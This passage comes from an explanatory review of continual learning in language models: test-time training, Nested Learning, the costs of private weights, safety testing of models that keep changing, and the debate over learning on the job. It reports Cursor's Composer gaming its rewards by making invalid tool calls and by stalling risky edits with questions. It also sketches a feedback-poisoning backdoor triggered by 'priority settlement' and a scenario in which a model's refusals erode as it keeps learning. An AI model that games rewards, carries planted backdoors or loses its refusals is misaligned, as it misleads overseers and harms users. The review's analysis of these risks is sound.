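| Sparse memory fine-tuning | One fact or short passage at a time, with paraphrases | 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages | 1.3 billion | Text to learn from |
| SEAL | One passage at a time | Eight passages | 7 billion | Questions with answers, for the outer loop |
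| Cartridges | 100,000 to 484,000 tokens of documents | None, though two cartridges worked together | 8 billion | Documents to learn from |

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the methods learned different things on different models. Sparse memory fine-tuning has worked over the longest sequence of updates, but each update was a fact or a short passage. SDFT has the best evidence for learning skills, but that evidence covers only three skills learned in a row, with far more examples than an employee would normally provide. If the accounts assistant received one correction every working day, it would need about 250 updates a year, many of them about how to do a task.

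The methods could also complement each other, because SDFT determines what text the model trains on, while LoRA and sparse memory fine-tuning determine which weights change. A developer could in principle use SDFT to train only selected memory slots. If the two protections work independently, this should cause less forgetting than either alone, but the slots might not have enough influence to change a complex skill.

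All these models are small by current standards. The largest in the table has 14 billion weights, compared with about 379 billion for the K2 Team's largest model. SDFT may work better in larger models, since its advantage grew between 3 and 14 billion weights and larger models usually learn better from their context. But that trend was measured in only three sizes of one model family, on a single chemistry test. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also say the link between KL divergence and forgetting is unknown in the largest and most capable models. A more convincing test would give one of those models several hundred corrections in succession, including facts and skills, and regularly retest it on the earliest ones.

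## Architectures that keep learning while they run

SDFT, SEAL and sparse memory fine-tuning all change a model's weights in separate training runs. Some researchers have instead designed models in which certain weights change while the model processes input.

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. For every token, an attention layer adds two lists of numbers to the key-value cache, a key for finding that token again and a value that holds the information to pass on. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query with all the stored keys and mixes the values whose keys match best. It therefore makes 100 times as many comparisons at token 100,000 as at token 1,000.

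A fast-weight layer compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size set of numbers, called fast weights, so token 100,000 takes no more computation to process than token 1,000. The fast weights change as the model reads, unlike the slow weights, which change only during training.

### Test-time training

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built a layer that updates its fast weights by gradient descent, the same method that trains the whole model. Slow weights θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q turn each token x_t into a key, a value and a query. The layer contains a small network f with fast weights W, and it trains f to predict the value from the key. The inner loss is the squared distance between the predicted value and the real one:

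ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(θ_K x_t; W) − θ_V x_t‖²

The layer takes a gradient step to reduce this loss:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

Here η is the step size. The layer's output is f(θ_Q x_t; W_t), the answer that the updated network gives to the query.

The two-weight model can serve as f. Suppose a document says that the financial year starts in April, and the model has just reached the word "April":

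1. The slow weights turn the token into the key (1, 0), the value 4 and the query (1, 0).
2. The fast weights are still (0, 0), so f predicts 0 and the loss is (0 − 4)² = 16.
3. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 4) × (1, 0) = (−8, 0). With a step size of 0.25, the fast weights become (2, 0).
4. The layer applies the new weights to the query and outputs 2, which is halfway to the stored value.

The layer then discards the token. A later question about the financial year could produce the same query and get 2. But suppose the next token has the key (1, 1) and the value 0. Its gradient is (4, 4), the weights move to (1, −1), and that query now gets only 1. Overlapping keys cause forgetting within a single document, just as overlapping inputs did when the two-weight model learned tasks A and B.

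Developers prepare the model for this in an outer round of training. They run the inner updates on many texts, measure how well the whole model predicts the next token, and adjust the slow weights to improve those predictions. If storing "April" under a particular key helps with later tokens, the outer training makes that kind of key more likely. This requires calculating how a change in the slow weights would alter the inner gradient steps, which involves gradients of gradients.

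Sun and colleagues tested models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Like a transformer's, their models' predictions kept improving through 32,000 tokens of context. Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after about 16,000. The more powerful version of their layer was slow because it moved so much data in and out of the processor's memory.

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) dispute that layers like this work by memorising keys and values. They show that many such layers are equivalent to a form of linear attention, which adds keys and values into a running summary of fixed size. This weakens the comparison with a student who remembers more by studying harder, though it doesn't make the layers less useful.

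### The end-to-end version

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) drops the task of predicting values from keys. Its model, TTT-E2E, trains on the text it reads by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. It uses ordinary attention for the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step to reduce its prediction error on them, which makes about 128 updates for a 128,000-token document. The updates change only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. A second feed-forward layer beside each of these stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

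The outer training prepares the starting weights for these updates. Tandon and colleagues tested its effect on a small model with no attention. When they trained the model in the ordinary way, updating it as it processed text improved it only slightly. When the outer training had prepared its starting weights, the updated model did almost as well as one with full attention, which can use the entire text.

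In models with 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted the next token better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed a text of that length 2.7 times as fast. The advantage in prediction was small. Among models with 760 million weights, tested on 8,000-token texts, the loss was 2.805 instead of 2.827, which means TTT-E2E gave the correct token about 2% more probability on average.

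TTT-E2E was already ahead before its first update, so only part of this advantage came from learning during reading. Tandon and colleagues suggest that it starts ahead because its weights need to suit only the current part of the text, and later updates will adapt them to the rest. But without updates, a model limited to 8,000 tokens of attention fell further behind one with full attention as texts got longer.

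TTT-E2E did badly when it had to find one exact detail. In the easiest of these tests, the model had to recover a passkey hidden in irrelevant text:

| Length of text | Full attention | Last 8,000 tokens, no updates | TTT-E2E | Share of text within the last 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 26% | 24% | 25% |
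| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 7% | 6% | 6% |

TTT-E2E scored about as well as a model would if it found the passkey only when attention could still reach it, so the updates seem to have preserved almost nothing of the passkey. This is a serious weakness in an accounts assistant, which needs to remember details such as "April" as well as the general style of the company's documents.

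Training is also slower than with full attention. At 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pretraining, it took 3.4 times as long. Tandon and colleagues think starting from an existing transformer could avoid most of this extra time, but have not tested this.

### Better predictions without better recall

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) found a similar gap between prediction and recall in released models that had no special preparation. Each model could see about 2,000 tokens and took a gradient step after every 128. On 20 books, these updates lowered the loss of a model with 1.7 billion weights from 3.093 to 2.922. Letting the same model see 32,000 tokens at once, without updates, lowered the loss only to 3.091.

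On eight benchmarks, however, cutting the context to 2,000 tokens lowered scores by 6 to 50 percentage points, and updating the weights on the full document recovered none of the loss. Saka concludes that the models adapted to a document's style and vocabulary without learning to retrieve its contents. In models that already had a form of linear attention, the updates improved predictions by less than 1%, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that weight updates and linear attention do much the same thing.

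*Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), which covers models trained from the start to use fast weights, also warns that average loss can fall without retrieval improving. One reason is that exact details make up very little of most texts. If a passkey takes up six of 128,000 tokens, a model can forget it completely with almost no effect on its average loss.

Fast weights can store exact details if the memory is large enough. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) added a memory with 262,144 slots per layer to small models based on designs with about 112 million weights. Each token uses only eight slots, which limits computation and the overlap between tokens. They hid five codes in a text and asked the models for one of them. After one reading, several of the models were right less than 10% of the time. After a second reading, accuracy often exceeded 50%, and further readings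 raised it above 70%. The memory worked on texts of 128,000 tokens, even though the models were trained on texts of only 4,000. An assistant built this way could store a detail like "April", but it might have to read the whole file several times.

### Nested Learning and Hope

In a transformer, attention takes in new information at every token, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe these as two extremes and propose a range of speeds in between. Their model, Hope, comes mainly from Google. It has a chain of feed-forward blocks, each with its own interval C between updates. After every C tokens, a block adds up the gradients from those tokens and changes its weights:

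θ_new = θ − η Σ ∇L(θ; x_t)

Suppose one block updates every 16 tokens, another every 512 and a third every 8,192. The first block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. The third may still hold that knowledge, and some of it can return to the first because the outer training connects the blocks' starting weights.

Hope's other main part is a memory that controls more of its own learning. The networks that produce keys and values change during reading, whereas Sun and colleagues' layer keeps those slow weights fixed. The model also generates its own training targets, step sizes and rates of forgetting. This memory extends Titans, an earlier Google design that, according to *Decision Titan* (2026), added a forgetting gate and momentum to test-time training. Momentum lets earlier gradients influence the current update.

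Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope from scratch with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. They also tested its ability to find details in 16,000-token texts:

| Test | Transformer | Hope |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight language and common-sense tests, 760 million weights | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| The same tests, 1.3 billion weights | 53.4% | 58.0% |
| Finding a passkey | 79.8% | 100% |
| Finding a number | 94.2% | 78.2% |
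| Finding the right one of several keys | 61.4% | 14.8% |

Hope did better than the transformer on the general tests and worse on most tests of recall. Its win on passkeys may be due more to the weakness of that transformer than to Hope's design, since Tandon and colleagues' larger transformer found every passkey at the same length. A version of Hope with full attention and the multi-speed blocks recalled details about as well as the transformer Hope was compared with.

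Hope's good general scores depended more on the changing network that produces values than on the multi-speed blocks. Removing that network lowered average accuracy on common-sense tests from 58.1% to 55.1%, while removing the multi-speed blocks lowered it to 57.3%.

The blocks seemed more useful when a model had to learn one thing after another. Behrouz and colleagues added them to Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and trained these further on 15 billion tokens. The modified models then learned to sort text into categories introduced in stages, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. They were more accurate than both the original design with examples in its context and elastic weight consolidation.

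In another test, a model studied Manchu and Kalamang in turn and then translated both into English. With ordinary in-context learning, it did far worse than when it studied each language separately. Adding three levels of memory almost eliminated that loss. This test is the most direct evidence that updates at several speeds can protect older learning, but it involves only two languages.

Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), said the approach could "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The full paper, however, says forgetting is not solved in general, because a network's capacity is limited.

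### Attempts to reproduce the results

No independent group appears to have reproduced Hope's main language results. retentionlabs' *Nested Learning Reproduction* provides open-source code for the architecture, but the runs in its quick-start guide only check that the code works. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies a simpler, linear form of Hope's self-modifying memories to images, so it can't confirm the language results. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) uses the name of Hope's multi-speed memory for two stores of past prompts and responses, which is closer to keeping notes than to changing weights.

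Titans has had a more useful outside test. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt it from an ambiguous description because Google had not released the code. Their version did not always beat established models at filling in missing words, forecasting and making recommendations, which they blame on the way Titans splits its input into chunks. But adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone, so the results support the basic idea more than the claim that Titans is generally superior.

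### From one document to months of work

Working through a long document requires a different kind of memory from doing a long job. Saka reset the weights after every document, and Tandon and colleagues note that test-time training usually resets the model between independent test cases. An accounts assistant whose fast weights were reset this way would still lose Monday's correction by Tuesday.

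A developer could save the fast weights overnight instead. In the 760-million-weight version of TTT-E2E, about 88 million weights change during reading. At two bytes each, they would take up 176 megabytes per office, which is easy to store. It is less clear whether they would still be useful after a year. A year of 250 working days at 50,000 tokens a day would produce 12.5 million tokens and about 12,500 updates, roughly 100 times as many as in the longest test.

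A few experiments carry learning from one body of material to the next. Zhao and Jones fed their system's memory with text from several fields in turn without resetting it. It adapted quickly to each field, but learning later fields often erased earlier gains. Tandon and colleagues cite a robotics experiment in which a system that trained on its own video stream improved much more when researchers didn't reset it. The language and classification tests of Hope also involve learning in sequence, but each follows a short, planned series of lessons.

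Hope has come closest to handling as much text as a year's work involves. After fine-tuning for the test, it still answered questions well about texts of up to 10 million tokens, or 200 days of the assistant's records. But those questions ask for facts from a single text, so they don't test whether the model can learn a procedure and use it on new work. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) trained small language models on passages of 1,024 tokens, far less text than an office job involves.

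Another approach stores quickly learned lessons as text and trains the model's ordinary weights more slowly. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines revised instructions with reinforcement learning. On tasks in code, mathematics and fact-checking, this combination matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone with 1.4 to 3 times fewer training examples. The weights also moved less from their starting point, and the model remained better at learning later tasks. The changes last, unlike those in fast weights that reset after each document. But the method needs a reward for each attempt, which is seldom available in office work.

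For fast weights, the outer training may be an obstacle to longer memory, because it rewards the model for learning things that help within one training text. For TTT-E2E, those texts were at most 128,000 tokens long, which is less than three days of work for the accounts assistant. So nothing in the training directly rewards a model for remembering in December what it learned in April.

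## Why deployed models stay frozen, and whether they must change

Even if a model could learn for years without forgetting, its developer would have to either keep separate weights for each customer, which is expensive, or train one shared model on every customer's work, which mixes their data. Either way, people would soon be using a model that nobody had tested in its current form.

### The cost of separate weights

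A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte at one byte per weight. Some commercial models are this large. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, a model from the programming software company Cursor, has 1.04 trillion weights. Storing a separate full copy for each of 10,000 customers would take about 10,000 terabytes.

Running the copies would cost more than storing them. To produce a token, processors have to read the weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for that token. Companies therefore process many users' requests in a batch, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. This works only if every request in the batch uses the same weights.

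In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 needs a batch of more than 2,400 sequences to run efficiently. Someone running a private version alone might need over 100 times as much computation for the same output. If a small accounts office pays $100 a month for computation on a shared model, the same work could cost $10,000 a month on the office's own weights.

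A large company could fill its own batches, so Patel expects private weights to favour big organisations. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also suggests that companies might pay for their own version of a model, trained on their code, internal documents and messages. It compares the cost with a senior engineer's pay of $200,000 or more a year. The start-up Engram aims to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

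The cost falls sharply if customers share most of the weights and each has only a small LoRA adapter. Google's Vertex AI already lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. According to Transformer, the technique suits small updates but not large changes in skill, so the cost of private weights depends partly on how much of a job the model can learn through an adapter.

### Private data in shared weights

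Training one model on every customer's work keeps the batches full but puts confidential information at risk. Suppose a supplier secretly gives one company a 12% discount, and the shared model trains on that company's ledger. When another customer asks what discount the supplier usually offers, the model might answer 12%.

This risk grows as training methods get better at teaching facts. Self-distillation (SDFT) taught a model enough about recent disasters to answer most detailed questions about them from memory. The same method could also teach a model the discount, unless software removed it before training.

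If the discount is in a note, the developer can delete the note. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Going back to an earlier version of the model would erase everything it had since learned from other customers.

Customers could also refuse to share their data. Patel expects AI companies to respond by subsidising customers who share it, and perhaps withholding their best models from those who don't.

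### Poisoned feedback

A shared model would also learn from dishonest users. Patel asks how a developer could stop them from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

For example, a fraudulent supplier could open hundreds of accounts and ask the assistant to check invoices. The supplier would praise it for approving any invoice containing the words "priority settlement" and complain whenever it questioned one. If the model trains on this feedback, it might learn to approve such invoices for every customer. Tests with ordinary invoices would not reveal the problem, because they wouldn't contain that phrase. The developer could limit each account's influence on an update, but the supplier could open more accounts.

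### Safety tests of a changing model

Safety testers assume that users will get the model they tested. The Oxford initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how this assumption could fail. CodeBot passes its tests and then keeps learning from its users, some of whom are security researchers who discuss software flaws for legitimate reasons. After six months, CodeBot may have more knowledge of how to attack computers than it had during testing.

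CodeBot may also become less willing to refuse dangerous requests. Some users respond to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will learn to give in when users say this. A criminal who lies about his job is just as pleased with the answer as a real professional, so his feedback has the same effect.

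Training a model after deployment could plausibly weaken its refusals, since even harmless training can damage unrelated abilities. In the SDFT experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions more than halved a model's score for following instructions. The researchers didn't measure refusals, but developers usually teach refusals and instruction-following late in training, and both depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities.

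Computer scientist Yejin Choi raised the same concern at Davos in January 2026, saying that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore", Transformer reports. Many methods for making models safe have a similar weakness because they assume a single, unchanging base model, as *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes.

As one remedy, the Oxford initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before someone must test it again. KL divergence could measure the drift, but it is an average, so it can hide the changes that matter most. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a model could start complying with every dangerous request with almost no change in its average behaviour. The developer would have to measure drift on dangerous requests separately and keep those tests out of the training data, because a model trained on them might learn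 to pass them without becoming safer.

Another suggestion is to check the internal mechanisms that produce refusals after every update. Researchers can find some of these mechanisms in a fixed model, but have no mature way to track them as training changes the weights. The initiative also proposes logging what a model learns and keeping the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. Patel suggests that governments inspect AI companies monthly or quarterly instead of concentrating on the period just before release.

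### Frequent releases and Cursor's experiments

Most companies avoid these problems by updating their models in steps. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), most providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. Cursor, by contrast, updates some of its models several times a day.

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In Jain's simplified version of the training, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

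0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

This is on-policy training, so each update requires reactions to the current version. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same amount of work, programmers would have accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main improvement was fewer unwanted suggestions.

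Acceptance is an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that focusing on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how much accepted text stays in the code. Cursor's real reward formula is more complicated than Jain's example and accounts for the size of each suggestion.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

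1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version for significant losses of ability.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it.

In a test that compared versions on real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Responses also came 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error, and the quality improvements are modest.

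Composer also found ways to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the training.

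These experiments show that a company can update the weights of a widely used product several times a day. But Cursor has unusually good conditions for this, because the work is narrow, the product has a huge number of users, and feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour. The model learns what suits programmers in general, so this training would not teach it, for example, that one office's financial year begins in April. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

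Testing each version before release also avoids the worst of the Oxford initiative's scenario, because each version is fixed while Cursor tests it. Outside evaluators would struggle to keep up, however, because Cursor could release 67 new versions during a two-week evaluation.

### Patel's case for learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argues that such updates fall well short of what an employee does. He spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors got much better by noticing small things about his audience and his taste. A model could improve within a session when he rewrote its paragraphs, but it lost that improvement when the session ended.

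Patel thinks workers are valuable mainly because of this improvement, rather than their raw intelligence. He doubts that notes can replace it, and illustrates why with the example of saxophone students who inherit only written instructions. He predicted that if AI progress stopped in 2025, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He was willing to make an even bet that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

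In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) adds that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills at work. But teaching a common skill once can be more efficient than having every copy learn it separately, as Patel partly concedes.

Patel's example of a biologist is more convincing. Part of her job is to look at slides and decide whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that his field could easily train a model to do this. Patel replies that it would not be worth the effort, because every laboratory prepares slides differently and the next small task would need another training project.

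This argument assumes that much of a job's value comes from local knowledge that developers can't teach in advance and workers can't fully write down. The best evidence against it would be a frozen model that used good notes to improve as much as a new employee would over six months in that laboratory. Claude Opus 5.5's gains in Epoch AI's board game are a little evidence of this kind, but they came from ten playthroughs of one game.

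### Whether machines need to learn like people

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks much of Patel's difficulty comes from how he uses the models. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model his style, Patel could save a collection of them and supply it at the start of every session. Mowshowitz also points out that employers spend years training people, while few have put that much effort into training a single AI worker. His case would look weak if companies made that effort, with good examples and custom tools, and their assistants still stopped improving after a few weeks.

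Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, disputes Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from human learning. He thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he regards these as differences of degree that are already shrinking. If they stopped shrinking as models improved, Patel's view would be more plausible.

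The difference can still be very large. Cursor uses billions of tokens for each update to Composer, while an employee needs one remark to learn when the financial year starts. The comparison is rough because Cursor is looking for small average improvements across many programmers, but an office can't supply billions of tokens about its own habits.

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI objects to the goal of copying human learning. He expects language model systems to learn continually, but not the way people do. He compares copying human learning to building a bird when the industry already has the Wright brothers' aircraft and should be turning it into a Boeing 737. He argues that better models with more context will produce results that people can't distinguish from human learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context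 and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

Both arguments require that a model can use almost everything important about a job once it is in the context. One reason for doubt, given in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, is that context probably lets a model recombine ideas it already has, while changing the weights could create new ones. If gains from experience levelled off even as models and context windows grew, that would count against Lambert's view. Epoch AI's longer board-game runs hint at such a plateau, but they don't settle the question for the newest models.

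Lambert also doubts whether the public should have such systems. According to Transformer, he warned in his newsletter that a fast, personalised feedback loop to a company's AI system could have dystopian results, and said he would "rather not have it be an option presented to the masses at all".

### Forecasts from Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei does not describe the evidence in the remarks Transformer quotes, so outsiders have to judge his claim by what Anthropic and its competitors release.

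Douglas's forecast does not seem to have come true so far. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as yet to arrive, and the leading systems in October's tests still had fixed weights. The board-game results partly support the forecast if "satisfying" includes learning through notes. To fulfil it more clearly, a widely available model would have to keep improving at one customer's work over several months without losing older skills.

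Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted by Mowshowitz, gave a 50% chance of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028. He expects AI systems to become excellent programmers first and then speed up research on the remaining problems. Patel wrote in December 2025 that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning could take another five to ten years.

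### Whether imitation can produce a learner

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a more technical reason for doubt. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text written by people, whose brains changed over months or years as they learned. A frozen model can't change its weights, so to imitate the learning process as well as its results, it would have to reproduce the effects of those brain changes using only temporary calculations.

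To test this, Byrnes proposes training a model on text that contains no linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with matrices, and then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model would be unable to solve difficult problems that go beyond the books.

Byrnes bases his prediction on how transformers process text. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and results from later layers can't go directly to earlier layers at the next token. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. He thinks a model that wasn't trained on any of these ideas would have to work through the whole chain for every token, and would have too few layers to do it. A human student can spend weeks on the first idea before moving on to the next.

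A critic in the essay's discussion replies that the model can write down what it has understood, and that its early layers can then build on that explanation. He compares this to how reasoning models already solve problems that need more steps than they have layers. Byrnes answers that the explanation is just another textbook page, which the model must again understand from scratch. The critic agrees that current models would fail Byrnes's test, but thinks reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations it can understand quickly. He also doubts that automating AI research would require many completely new concepts.

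Byrnes says that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Success would be strong evidence against his view. The closest experiment described so far is the translation of Kalamang from a textbook, but the models had already learned about nouns, verbs and grammar from other languages. The tensor framework behind several of November's computer science results could also weaken his case if specialists find that models invented it and used it without retraining.

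Byrnes's argument applies only to relying on context alone. Even if he is right, AI systems could still learn continually through software that repeatedly collects new data and retrains the weights, as SEAL does with its self-edits.

### A different design

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, object that human engineers still do much of the learning for such software by choosing the data, designing the rewards and deciding which kind of training comes next. A child makes many of these choices herself. With a new toy, she may press things at random, copy a friend or ask an adult.

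Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observing, as babies do when they get better at telling apart the sounds of their native language. System B learns by acting, as children do when learning to walk by trial and error. System M controls when each one is used and what data it learns from. If the accounts assistant had such a system, it might respond to a rejected summary by studying older summaries with System A, then practising a new one with System B.

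The first two systems have complementary weaknesses. System A learns by observation, which scales well to large amounts of data but struggles to separate cause from coincidence. System B learns by action, which can discover new solutions but needs many attempts and a clear reward. System A can help System B by giving it a simpler description of the world and predicting the effects of B's actions.

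Dupoux and colleagues suggest building all this through a process inspired by evolution. In an inner loop, the system learns from experience, and an outer loop improves System M and the starting points of the other two systems. Test-time training has a similar structure, but its outer loop prepares a model to read text, while theirs would prepare a system to act in the world.

Their paper is a plan, with no working system to test. The plan depends on whether a machine can learn to do the engineers' part of the job at a reasonable cost. Cursor's experience supports their description of the problem, since people had to notice that Composer was exploiting its rewards and then fix those rewards. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago told Transformer that a human-level learner would have to collect its own training data and work out which problem it was trying to solve.

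A new design would be largely unnecessary if agents based on ordinary language models began to choose their own training data and set their own rewards, with engineers intervening less and less. SEAL already writes some of its own training material, but people still supply the passages and the test questions.
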